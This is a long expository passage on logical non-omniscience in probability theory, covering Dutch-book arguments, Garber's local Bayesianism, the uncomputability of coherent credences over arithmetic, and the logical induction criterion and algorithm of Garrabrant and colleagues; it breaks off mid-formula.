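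Pettigrew also extends Lewis's argument for conditionalization to this kind of learning. Before the agent learns that A and B exclude each other, only one set of weights gives her credences: 0.3 on A alone, 0.1 on B alone, 0.1 on both and 0.5 on neither. When she rules out "both", she should remove its weight and divide the others by 0.9. Her credences become about 0.33 in A, 0.11 in B and 0.44 in C. If she planned to respond differently, a bookie who knew her plan could make a book against her. She does not need to have had a credence in "A and B exclude each other" beforehand. However, while all eight possibilities were open, many sets of weights fit her credences, so the rule would have allowed many responses to learning what C means.

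### Learning that a theory explains an old observation

Daniel Garber (1983) took up logical omniscience because of a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein found that his new field equations accounted for the shift, he became more confident in them. But he was already certain of the shift, and conditionalizing on something one is certain of changes nothing. Garber proposed that Einstein learned a logical fact, that the equations entail the shift. A logically omniscient scientist would have known this as soon as he wrote down the equations.

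Garber also found it absurd that the theory treats logical ignorance as irrational and empirical ignorance as merely unfortunate. He argued that someone who does not know the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than someone who does not know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

One way to represent logical learning is Good's evolving probability, which treats coherence as a goal that an agent approaches as she discovers more. Garber rejected this approach because it places few constraints on her credences along the way and does not specify whether her credence in a hypothesis should rise or fall when she learns that it entails some evidence. He also argued that it fails to explain Einstein's case. Learning the entailment requires only that Einstein's credence in the shift, given the equations, become 1, and it was 1 already because he was certain of the shift.

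Garber instead has the agent conditionalize on the logical fact. Suppose a scientist gives credence 0.2 to "the equations are true and entail the shift" and 0.1 to "the equations are true and do not entail it", so her credence in the equations is 0.3. If her credence in the entailment is 0.5, she should raise her credence in the equations to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, when she learns that the entailment holds. Garber shows that such an increase is possible, but not that every rational scientist would make it.

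To allow a credence of 0.5 in an entailment, Garber gives up the idea of a single language in which a scientist could state everything. He compares his alternative, local Bayesianism, to a pocket calculator used for one problem at a time. The agent lists the sentences that matter to the problem and treats each as an unanalysed unit. "The equations entail the shift" is also a unit, even though its truth depends on the contents of the two sentences it relates. The possibilities are all the ways of making these units true or false that respect "and", "or" and "not". Garber also requires that, in any possibility where a hypothesis is true and entails some evidence, the evidence is true.

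This excludes bookies who profit from the internal structure of a unit. If "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" is a unit, the agent may price it at 50 cents, and a bookie who has computed the digit has an unfair advantage. But the agent must still recognise every tautology she can build from her units, and a bookie may use any she misses. Garber preferred this approach to making coherence depend on what each agent knows about logic, which he thought would give up too much of the mathematics of probability and introduce the disputed notion of knowledge.

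### Where to draw the line

Eells argues that Garber's approach demands both too much and too little of the agent. It requires her to be certain of every tautology in her units, however long, but lets her doubt "for all x, if x is F, then x is F", because her language does not analyze "all" and so treats this sentence as a single unit. A richer language would have the same problem, since it would have immensely complex logical truths of its own and would still leave out some simple ones.

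The approach can even require an agent to be certain of one entailment while letting her doubt another of the same form. Suppose a theory entails some evidence, and both are very complex combinations of simpler sentences. If each is a single unit on the agent's list, she may be unsure of the entailment. But if she built two sentences with the same structure from the units on her list, she would have to be certain that the first entailed the second. Someone who could see one entailment would hardly miss the other. Mahtani's test has a similar weakness.

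According to Eells, Hacking's approach has the opposite fault of demanding too little. Hacking does not allow the bookie to know more mathematics than the agent. If she has not noticed that her credences are incoherent, then he has not noticed either and cannot use the book. Hacking's approach therefore rules out only incoherence that she knows about.

Eells concludes that the limit should depend on complexity. Rational agents would have to recognise simple logical facts but not very complex ones, or perhaps they would count as more rational the more complex the facts they recognised. This would rule out possibilities that an agent could exclude by easy reasoning, and bookies whose profit depended on reasoning beyond the limit. It fits most people's judgment that a rational agent should know the sum of 17 and 25 but need not know the factors of a 600-digit number. However, Eells did not define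 a measure of complexity, and without one there is no exact account of which books are valid.

### How little may an agent think?

If an agent may assign any credence to a claim she has not proved or disproved, an agent who proves nothing can hardly be criticized. In the example above with eight possibilities, any credences in the three sentences were coherent as long as she ignored how the sentences were related.

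Hacking's approach constrains agents only with respect to reasoning they have already done. For any logical truth, there could be someone who has not ruled out its falsity, so the approach may seem to require nothing at all. Pettigrew replies that it still constrains some people. A logic teacher who has proved a formula many times has ruled out its falsity, so if a lapse leaves her with credence 0.5 in it, she is incoherent even by Hacking's standard.

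Pettigrew's answer to the lazy agent uses a theorem that Good proved in 1967. If an agent will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the option with the highest expected value, she never expects free information to make her later decisions worse, and she expects it to improve them if it might change her choice. Suppose that tomorrow she can buy the ticket on the digit of pi for 50 cents. If she does not compute the digit, she expects to gain nothing. If she computes it first, she has a 50% chance of finding that it is odd and making 50 cents, and otherwise she will not buy. She therefore expects to gain 25 cents from computing the digit, and should do so if it costs her less than that.

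This takes account of the effort of reasoning, which Savage complained about. It also explains why the same ignorance may be worse in one person than in another. A logic teacher can check a standard law almost without effort, whereas a student who has just started learning truth tables may have to work hard. The agent's own effort replaces any separate measure of complexity.

But an agent who should have computed the digit may still price the ticket at 50 cents without being incoherent. Her mistake was failing to investigate, so the bookie's winning bet remains invalid on Pettigrew's account. The value of investigating also depends on her existing credences. If she were 99.99% sure for no good reason that the digit was odd, she would buy the ticket without computing the digit. She would expect the computation to be worth only 0.005 cents, so skipping it would seem reasonable to her.

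Some errors can be seen only across many prices. Suppose an agent prices "the nth digit of pi is odd" at 90 cents for each of a thousand digits that neither she nor the bookie has computed. Hacking's standard permits each of these prices, and all of them together. A bookie who sells her the thousand tickets receives $900. About half of the digits computed so far are odd, so if these are typical, he will pay out around $500. He doesn't need to know anything she doesn't, but this is not a Dutch book, because he could lose money. Her prices still seem wrong, especially if she keeps charging and paying 90 cents as the results come in.

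### Why coherent credences cannot be computed

A known method can compute any digit of pi, given enough time, but no method can determine, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is true. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine whether credences can be coherent over all the sentences of arithmetic and still be accessible to a reasoner. Hilary Putnam had asked for both a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a "learning machine" could use.

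They prove results for three sets of requirements, assuming that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, is consistent.

| What the credences must satisfy | Result |
|---|---|
| Certainty of every truth of arithmetic, and addition of credences for claims that arithmetic makes incompatible | No formula of arithmetic can define them |
| Certainty of every theorem of Peano arithmetic, addition for provably incompatible claims, and Gaifman's condition | In arithmetic they match the truth exactly, so no formula can define them |
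| The same without Gaifman's condition | A computer can approach them in the limit but cannot compute them |

Gaifman's condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, requires the credence in "some number is F" to be the limit of the credences in "some number up to n is F" as n grows. Equivalently, the credence in "every number is F" must be the limit of the credences in "every number up to n is F". Mercier and colleagues show that the first set of requirements already implies this condition, because it allows only possibilities in which the standard numbers are the only numbers.

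The condition is far more demanding than it sounds. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or disproved. Each instance is easy to settle by calculation. If the conjecture is true, the axioms prove every instance, so the agent must be certain that the first n instances hold, however large n is. By Gaifman's condition, she must then be certain of the conjecture itself. Repeating this argument for more complicated sentences shows that she must be certain of every arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences, so no formula can define her credences, and no computer can calculate them.

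The third set is much weaker. The agent must be certain of what the axioms prove, but may be unsure about a true sentence that they do not settle. Even so, she could not compute her credences. Suppose a computer could calculate them to any desired accuracy. It could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and build up a list:

1. For each sentence, it calculates the credence that everything on the list so far is true together with the sentence, and the credence that everything on the list is true together with its negation.
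2. The two credences add up to a positive number, so at least one is positive. The computer increases the accuracy of its calculation until it can tell that one of them is.
3. It adds the sentence or its negation to the list accordingly.

For each sentence, the finished list would contain either the sentence or its negation. The list would be consistent, since an inconsistent combination has credence 0. It would include every theorem, because the negation of a theorem has credence 0. The computer could therefore decide every sentence in a consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

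Approximating each credence only from below would not help. The credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and the computer could use these bounds to find both values.

The theorem applies to any reasoner that a computer could imitate, regardless of its speed or memory. Such a reasoner must violate the classical axioms somewhere in arithmetic, so there is always a Dutch book against it by the classical definition. If every such book were valid, every computable reasoner would be at fault for failing to do something impossible.

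### Coherence in the limit

Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring less of the agent. She might only have to be certain of B given that A is true and that A implies B, which is close to the extra rule Garber used. Another way around the theorem is to have a computer produce new credences each day. These may be incoherent, provided they approach coherent ones over time. The theorem still rules out computing the final credences, but the computer only has to compute each day's.

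A variant of the construction behind their positive result shows how this can work. Each day, a computer goes through the sentences in a fixed order and searches for proofs a little longer than those it could find the day before. It accepts each sentence unless it finds a proof that the sentence contradicts the axioms or something it has already accepted, in which case it accepts the negation. It gives credence 1 to whatever it accepts and 0 to the rest. The accepted sentences may contain contradictions that the computer has not yet found, so its credences may be incoherent on any particular day. But once its answers for all the sentences before a given one have settled, its answer for that sentence can change at most once more. Every credence therefore settles eventually, and the final credences are coherent. Mercier and colleagues average several sets of final credences like these to obtain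 credences between 0 and 1 that can change by conditionalization.

They nevertheless consider credences that can be computed only in the limit useless to finite beings. Someone computing such a credence cannot tell whether it has settled, how far it is from its final value, or whether that value is higher or lower. Many statistical methods also reach the truth only in the limit, but statisticians can often say how quickly their errors shrink. Here, no method can give such a guarantee for every sentence. A program that could always calculate how long to wait for a given accuracy could also compute the final credences, which the theorem rules out.

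The objection is a strong reason not to rely on the limit alone. If "the nth digit of pi is odd" always comes before "the nth digit of pi is even" in the computer's order, the computer will price the ticket on odd at a dollar until it finds a proof that the digit is even. It will eventually be right about every digit, but until then its prices are worse than the 50 cents that an agent who has computed nothing would set. Getting reasonable prices before the proof is found requires a further standard that applies to credences while they are still incoherent.

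## The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes such a standard. It treats an agent's changing credences as prices in a market that opens every day. Her prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, and she is a logical inductor, if no bookie with limited computing power could win money from her without limit while never risking more than a fixed sum. This weakens the classical Dutch-book condition, as Hacking and Eells had urged, by changing what the bookie can work out, which possibilities count and how much of his own money he may risk.

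### Markets and lists of proofs

The agent prices the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A pricing gives each sentence a price from 0 to 1, and a market is a sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. Pₙ(A) is the price in dollars, on day n, of a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. The agent will buy or sell any quantity at that price, including a fraction of a ticket. The definition requires that a single computer program can calculate all the prices.

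Garrabrant and colleagues picture the agent filling in a large spreadsheet of prices, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. Writing the prices down separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count to tell whether a long row of ones has an even sum. The prices need not be coherent on any given day.

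The market runs alongside a deductive process, a growing list of proved sentences. Formally, the process is a computable sequence of finite lists D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing everything on the one before. In the paper's main example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. We can also imagine mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a public database. The list settles bets, but it grows slowly, so a good agent should give many theorems a high price long before they appear on it.

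### Plausible worlds

On any day, the list leaves most sentences undecided, so a bookie's winnings depend on how those sentences might turn out. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". Equations such as "1 + 1 = 2" and sentences that begin with "every" or "some" count as unanalysed units, much as in Garber's local Bayesianism. Until the list settles "1 + 1 = 2", the equation is false in some plausible worlds, but no plausible world makes both the equation and its negation true.

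Plausible worlds resemble Hacking's personal possibilities, but they do not depend on what the agent knows. The list of proved sentences grows whether or not she reads it, so she cannot protect her prices by refusing to think. Because the list and any particular set of bets are both finite, a computer can also check which worlds are plausible as far as those bets are concerned, but it could not always check which worlds agree with everything that Peano arithmetic will ever prove.

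Every tautology built from "and", "or" and "not", however long, is true in every plausible world. But unlike in Garber's approach, failing to recognize one counts against the agent only if a bookie with limited time can keep profiting from mistakes of that kind.

### Traders

In logical induction, the bookie is a trader, a rule that determines each day what to buy and sell at the agent's prices. In an example from the paper, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, its negation at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader buys four tickets on the equation and sells three on its negation and one on the conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. The trader gains $1.53 in a world where the equation is true and the conjecture false, and 53 cents in a world where both are true. It loses $6.47 in a world where the equation is false and the conjecture true, which is plausible until the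 list settles the equation.

In general, let W(A) be 1 if A is true in world W and 0 if it is false. If the trader buys bᵢ tickets on each sentence Aᵢ on day n, with a negative number for a sale, its result in W is

b₁(W(A₁) − Pₙ(A₁)) + … + bₖ(W(Aₖ) − Pₙ(Aₖ)).

This is the sum from the Dutch book theorem, except that each day's stakes may now depend on the prices up to and including that day's. For example, one trader in the paper compares the prices of A and "not not A", then buys the cheaper ticket and sells the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the difference in price. If A costs 50 cents and "not not A" costs 40, the trader sells a tenth of a ticket on A and buys a tenth of one on "not not A". The payouts cancel in every plausible world, leaving a profit of one cent. Like the bookie in the whale example, this trader can profit whatever A is about.

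The criterion covers only traders that run in polynomial time. On day n, the trader's program must write out its strategy in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. Suppose that on day n the agent prices claims about n-digit numbers. A trader has enough time to add two of them, but no known method for ordinary computers finds the prime factors of every n-digit number in polynomial time. The limit partly settles how much time and which methods to allow, which the could-have-known standard left open.

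### Exploitation

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one ticket each day. If the equation joins the list on day 10, the trader's net worth in the least and most favourable plausible worlds is as follows.

| Day | Worst plausible net worth | Best plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | +$5 | +$5 |
| 100 | +$50 | +$50 |

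The trader has to risk $4.50 before the proof arrives, so its first bets are not a Dutch book. But from day 10 on, it gains 50 cents a day in every plausible world, as long as the agent keeps her price.

The definition of exploitation generalises this example. A trader's net worth on day n in a world W is its total gain or loss in W from all its trades up to that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above, meaning that its losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit.

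A trader can exploit a market even if none of the tickets it buys ever pays out. Suppose that Peano arithmetic can prove "A or B" but neither A nor B, for example because A is undecidable and B is a differently worded claim that A is false. In the paper's example, a trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total.

| A | B | Tickets pay | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
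| True | True | $20 | +$15 |
| True | False | $10 | +$5 |
| False | True | $10 | +$5 |
| False | False | $0 | −$5 |

Before the proof of "A or B", the worst plausible net worth is −$5. The proof rules out the last row and raises the worst value to +$5, although neither A nor B will ever be added to the list. One such purchase is not exploitation, because the gain is limited. But if the agent keeps the same prices after the proof, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and gain at least $5 each time.

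The gains may even remain uncertain forever. Suppose that the agent prices an undecidable sentence at 50 cents on day 1 and halves the price each day. A trader that buys one ticket a day spends less than $1 in total, so it can never lose more than that. Since the sentence remains true in some plausible world, the trader's best plausible net worth grows by nearly a dollar a day. The trader therefore exploits the market, even though no proof will show that its tickets pay out. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the criterion as ruling out unbounded profit by traders with bounded risk, where "profit" has to include such possible gains.

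A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it relative to that process. Garrabrant and colleagues present this criterion as a weaker version of the condition Ramsey and de Finetti used. It differs from the basic Dutch-book argument in three ways.

| | Basic Dutch-book argument | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
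| What the bookie may work out | Any bets that follow from the prices | Only what a polynomial-time program can work out |
| Which possibilities count | All logically possible ones | The worlds plausible on each day |
| What counts against the agent | A loss in every possibility | Possible losses without limit, to a bookie whose own risk is limited |

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that for every deductive process, some computable market satisfies the criterion, so unlike classical coherence, it can be met.

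### Changing the possibilities

We can test each part of the definitions by removing it. Suppose we judged a trader's net worth by every assignment of "true" and "false", including those that contradict the list or misuse "and", "or" and "not". An agent could then satisfy the criterion by pricing every sentence at 50 cents for ever, without learning that 1 + 1 = 2. Each ticket that a trader held would be worth 50 cents more than its price in some assignments and 50 cents less in others, whatever the values of tickets on other sentences. The trader's worst possible loss would therefore always equal its best possible gain, so it could not limit its losses without also limiting its gains.

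If we instead counted only the worlds consistent with everything Peano arithmetic can prove, a trader could pile up bets on unproved theorems without appearing to take any risk. Suppose the trader pays 50 cents each day for a ticket on a new theorem, and the proof of the nth theorem reaches the list only on day 2ⁿ. Every bet will eventually win. But by day 1,024, the list has settled only ten of the 1,024 bets, and if the theorems are not otherwise connected, the trader's worst plausible net worth is −$502. This figure keeps falling without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market under the actual definition.

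Using plausible worlds keeps the test close to the no-advantage condition, because the trader gets no credit for being right about a theorem until the list confirms it. A more cautious trader could still exploit the same prices by waiting for each proof before buying its next ticket. It would never have more than 50 cents at risk, and its winnings would grow without limit, though very slowly.

### Limited losses and unlimited gains

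Without a limit on traders' losses, no market could satisfy the criterion. Suppose one trader buys a ticket every day on a sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, and another trader sells one. If the price on some day is p, the buyer may gain 1 − p from that day's trade, and the seller may gain p. Their best possible gains add up to $1 a day, so at least one trader's possible gains grow without limit. If this alone counted as exploitation, the agent would be exploited whatever prices she set.

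The limit also excludes some traders that make a profit on every completed trade. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys ten tickets when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with a hundred, a thousand and so on. If it buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, it makes $2 on the first batch and $20 on the second. But it spends $4, then $40, then $400 on tickets that might turn out to be worthless, so its worst plausible net worth falls to −$4, then −$38, then −$378. A trader that never held more than one ticket would risk only 40 cents and gain 20 cents on each cycle, so it would exploit the market if the price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents.

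Gains must be unlimited to count as exploitation because a trader's program can contain answers it did not compute. Suppose the program already includes the 87,653rd digit of pi. The trader can use the digit in almost no time and win the same 50 cents as a bookie who has computed it. If any sure gain counted as exploitation, a trader like this would exist for every theorem that the agent priced below a dollar, and she would again have to be logically omniscient.

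Setting a higher threshold would not help, because a program containing two million digits could make a million dollars. To win without limit from an agent who eventually corrects each price, a trader must keep finding new answers, which requires a method. The restriction to polynomial time matters only when the trader needs such a method. An agent therefore fails the criterion only if its mistakes continue in some form forever, not because of a single price or even a single day's prices.

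### A sentence about its own price

The criterion also requires the trader's stakes to vary continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could defeat any agent by betting on sentences about that agent's prices. Because a program calculates the prices, sentences of arithmetic can describe them, and a technique of Gödel's lets a sentence refer to itself. Let Xₙ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

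If the agent prices Xₙ below 50 cents, Xₙ is true and a ticket is worth a dollar. If she prices it at 50 cents or more, Xₙ is false and a ticket is worth nothing. A trader that buys one ticket when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise makes more than 50 cents on each purchase and at least 50 cents on each sale, so the agent loses money at every price. Charlotte lost money because she was unsure of her own credence, but this agent would lose even if she knew her own price exactly.

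The trader wins because its stake jumps from buying one ticket to selling one as the price reaches 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such jumps. A continuous version might buy one ticket at any price up to 49 cents, sell one at any price from 51 cents upwards, and change its stake evenly in between. It would buy a tenth of a ticket at 49.9 cents, sell a tenth at 50.1 cents and do nothing at 50 cents. The agent can therefore charge exactly 50 cents. Xₙ is then false, so the ticket is overpriced, but this trader does not sell any.

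This works for any continuous stake. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as limiting the trader's precision, since a small enough change in price barely changes its stake. They let traders calculate stakes from prices using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by numbers no smaller than 1. They describe this list as somewhat arbitrary. The resulting rules need to be continuous, quick to write down and able to detect many kinds of mistake.

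### A bookie who simulates the market

Continuity limits how a trader can respond to market prices, but a trader with enough time can get around this limit. The market is a program, so the trader can run it to compute the price of Xₙ before the market opens, then choose a fixed order whose size does not vary with the market price. For example, an order to buy one ticket at any price is continuous because its stake is constant.

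| Price p that the trader calculates | Order | Truth of Xₙ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $0.50 | Buy one ticket | True | 1 − p, which is more than $0.50 |
| $0.50 or more | Sell one ticket | False | p, which is at least $0.50 |

Garrabrant and colleagues note that anyone who can compute a day's price precisely enough can easily judge a similar sentence once that day is over. The simulating trader does the computation earlier. If it waits for the list to settle each bet before making the next, it never has more than 50 cents at risk and gains at least 50 cents a round, so it exploits the market.

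The argument works against every computable market, provided that the list eventually settles what each program outputs. No computable market could therefore satisfy a criterion that allowed every computable trader, just as none can satisfy classical coherence. Some bookies have to be excluded, even though their only advantage over the agent is speed, since everything they know follows from the agent's own program. On a literal reading of the could-have-known standard, the simulating trader's book is valid, because reasoning alone would have revealed the answer. But the answer depends on the agent's price and would change if the agent changed the price to match it.

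Restricting traders to polynomial time excludes the trader that simulates the market only if the market's program takes too long for a permitted trader to run, so a logical inductor must be slow. If a polynomial-time program could determine whether the price of each Xₙ was below 50 cents, a permitted trader could use it to win without limit. The original no-advantage condition prevented the bookie from knowing more than the agent, but here the agent needs an advantage over the traders, because she must be able to do calculations that no permitted trader has time for.

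### How much time to allow

The approach also works with limits other than polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because such calculations are convenient to combine in proofs. They say that limiting traders to a number of steps proportional to n² would make the resulting inductors "dumber" but faster. A limit proportional to n would also work. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, describes polynomial time as "not crucial to the definition". The limit can be changed without changing the method for setting prices, as long as there is a way to list all the permitted traders.

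This gives Eells part of what he wanted, a standard that depends on how complex the reasoning is. However, it measures the complexity of a method for answering an endless series of questions, not the complexity of any single question. It can distinguish adding n-digit numbers from factoring them, if factoring is as hard as it seems, but it cannot determine whether an agent should know the factors of a particular 600-digit number.

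The limit on traders' computing time also affects which agents violate the criterion. Suppose an agent keeps mispricing a series of sentences, and a trader could exploit this with n² steps on day n but not with any fixed multiple of n steps. She violates the criterion if traders are allowed polynomial time, but may satisfy it if they are allowed only time proportional to n. The definitions do not determine which limit is the right test of her reasoning.

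## How the algorithm is built from the criterion

The criterion rules out some prices but doesn't provide a way to find acceptable ones. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program whose prices satisfy it, which shows that a computable market can do so. Each day, the program computes how a growing collection of traders would trade at any given prices. It then chooses prices at which those traders together can gain almost nothing.

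In the basic Dutch-book argument, the agent posts her prices and the bookie then picks his bets. The algorithm reverses this order. A trader's strategy for the day is a formula that gives the trader's stakes at any prices, and the agent reads the formula before she sets the prices.

### One trader and one sentence

Suppose there is only one trader, and it bets on only one sentence, A. At price p it buys 2 × (0.6 − p) tickets, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. At 50 cents it would buy a fifth of a ticket and gain 10 cents if A were true. At 70 cents it would sell a fifth of a ticket and gain 14 cents if A were false. At 60 cents it makes no trade, so the agent sets that price, which she can do without knowing whether A is true.

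Some traders trade at every price. If a trader always buys one ticket, the agent sets the price at a dollar, so the trader breaks even if A is true and loses a dollar if A is false. If a trader always sells, the agent sets the price at 0, so the trader gives its tickets away. No other such traders exist, because a continuous stake that is never zero must be always positive or always negative.

This rule is older than logical induction. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes a game in which a forecaster announces probabilities and a sceptic bets against them. If the sceptic must first reveal a continuous formula for his stake, the forecaster can use the rule to ensure that the sceptic's capital never grows, whatever happens. The paper finds the price at which the stake is zero by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices, keeping the upper half if the sceptic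 would buy at the midpoint and the lower half otherwise. Ten halvings narrow the range to about a tenth of a cent.

Defensive forecasting was meant to turn standards for good forecasts into methods of forecasting. For example, events that a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. A sceptic can test this with a betting formula that makes money if such events happen too often or too rarely. A forecaster who keeps the sceptic from making money therefore meets the standard, at least as far as a continuous formula can test it. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) proves the same guarantee for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

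### Several sentences at once

A trader's stake on one sentence may depend on the prices of others, so the agent has to find all the prices together. Garrabrant and colleagues start from a rule for adjusting prices. Let V be a list of proposed prices, and let T(V)(A) be the number of tickets on A that the trader would buy at those prices, with a negative number for a sale. The adjusted price of A is

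fix(V)(A) = max(0, min(1, V(A) + T(V)(A))).

The rule raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. It does this by adding a quantity of tickets to a price, which is odd, as the paper acknowledges, but harmless because only the prices the rule leaves unchanged matter.

Such prices always exist. If the trader bets on k sentences, the possible lists of prices form a k-dimensional cube, and the rule moves each point of the cube to a point in the cube. The trader's stakes vary continuously with the prices, so the rule is continuous too. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. At such a point, the trader can buy only tickets that cost a dollar, since the rule would raise any lower price, and can sell only tickets that cost nothing. It therefore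 cannot gain on any sentence, whether true or false.

For example, a trader might compare the price p of A with the price q of its negation and buy 1 − p − q tickets on each, so that it buys both when the prices add up to less than a dollar and sells both when they add up to more. The rule leaves the prices unchanged only when they add up to exactly a dollar. The trader thus forces the agent to obey one of the laws of probability, but it doesn't determine the price of A, which could be 60 cents with its negation at 40, or 10 cents with its negation at 90.

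Brouwer's theorem does not give a way to find the fixed point. Applying the rule repeatedly may not reach it. With the trader that stops at 60 cents, the rule changes a price of 50 cents to 70 and a price of 70 back to 50, so the price would alternate between the two forever.

The exact price may also be a number that can't be written as a fraction. For example, a trader that buys ½ − p² tickets at price p stops buying when the price reaches √½ dollars, or about 70.71 cents. The algorithm therefore accepts approximate prices. On day n, it accepts a price if the trader could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which is about a tenth of a cent on day 10. At 70 cents, this trader would buy a hundredth of a ticket and could gain 0.3 cents, which is too much for day 10. A price of 70.7 cents is acceptable because the trader could gain only about 0.004 cents.

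The program looks for acceptable prices by testing finite lists of rational prices one at a time. With k sentences, there are only 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, so it can calculate the trader's result in each. The search always ends because the trader's possible gain varies continuously with the prices, and there are rational prices as close as necessary to the fixed point.

The trader's total gain over all days is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. This bound holds in every world, including worlds that contradict the list of proved sentences. It therefore also applies to trades on sentences about the agent's own prices, whether those sentences turn out true or false.

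The agent gives a price of 0 to every sentence the trader does not trade, which keeps each day's list of prices finite. Almost every theorem therefore starts at 0, and the agent corrects its price only when the trader trades it.

### Budgets

The price-setting step works against any single trader whose strategy the agent can calculate. To use it against all the traders at once, the algorithm limits how much each trader can lose, then adds their orders together and treats the sum as one trader. Without the limit, one trader's losses could hide another's exploitation of the agent. If one trader gained 50 cents a day and another lost 50 cents a day, their sum would gain nothing, and the price-setting step could leave the prices unchanged.

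Suppose a trader has a budget of b dollars. For each plausible world W, let x be the trader's net worth in W from earlier days, and let ℓ be the amount that today's order would lose in W. The trader has b + x dollars left in that world. The algorithm multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over all the plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, ℓ/(b + x)).

If the trader can afford today's loss in every plausible world, no ratio ℓ/(b + x) is above 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the order goes through unchanged. If the order could lose up to twice what the trader has left, the multiplier is ½. For example, a trader with a $1 budget that orders four tickets at 50 cents each could lose $2, so it gets only two.

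The algorithm calculates the trader's net worth from its original orders at full size. If that net worth has ever fallen to −b or below in a world that was plausible at the time, the algorithm cancels all the trader's later orders. The trader in the last example is worth −$2 by this count if its tickets are worthless, so it never trades again, even if the tickets turn out to be winners.

A budget therefore has no effect on a trader whose losses stay within it, but it can ruin a good trader that needs a larger one. In the previous section, a trader bought a 50-cent ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" every day, and the proof arrived on day 10. If the price stayed at 50 cents, the trader would fare as follows under different budgets.

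| Budget | Last day of trading | Lowest plausible net worth | Net worth on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Day 2 | −$1 | +$1 |
| $4 | Day 8 | −$4 | +$4 |
| $5 | None | −$4.50 | +$50 |

Only the trader with $5 is still trading when the proof arrives, and it goes on winning. Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a trader will need, because that depends on future prices and on when the proofs arrive. But a trader that exploits the market has, by definition, some limit on its losses, so if the algorithm runs a copy of the trader for every whole-dollar budget, at least one copy will have enough.

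The multiplier also varies continuously with the day's prices, and a program can calculate it using the operations allowed to traders. The price-setting step therefore still works on traders with budgets.

### Combining all the traders

To combine the traders, the algorithm first needs a list of them. No program can always tell which programs run in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard technique of pairing every program with every polynomial, such as n² or 5n³ + 2. On day n, the algorithm runs each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trades that day. The resulting list contains only polynomial-time traders, and it includes all of them because each one is paired with some polynomial large enough for it.

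The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k, so the algorithm has to run only n traders on day n. It multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up the results:

combined order on day n = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k with budget b).

The first trader's copy with a $1 budget has a weight of 1/4, its copy with a $2 budget has a weight of 1/8, and so on. The weights of all the traders' copies add up to 1.

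The program can finish the sum even though there are infinitely many budgets. It can calculate an amount C that none of the first n traders could have lost by day n, whatever the prices. A budget above C has no effect yet, so all copies of a trader with budgets above C place the same order. The program calculates that order once and gives it their total weight, 2^(−k−C).

The weights also limit the combined trader's losses. The copy of trader k with budget b can lose at most b dollars, which its weight reduces to b × 2^(−k−b). Since 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … equals 2, all the copies of trader k together can lose at most 2 × 2⁻ᵏ dollars. Summed over every k, this means the combined trader can lose at most 2 dollars in any plausible world.

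A simple case shows how the combined trader makes the prices improve. Suppose the first trader buys 0.6 − p tickets on each of a series of sentences, the second buys 0.8 − p, and no other trader takes an interest. While none of their copies has run out of money, the first trader has a total weight of 1/2 and the second a total weight of 1/4. The combined order is

½ × (0.6 − p) + ¼ × (0.8 − p),

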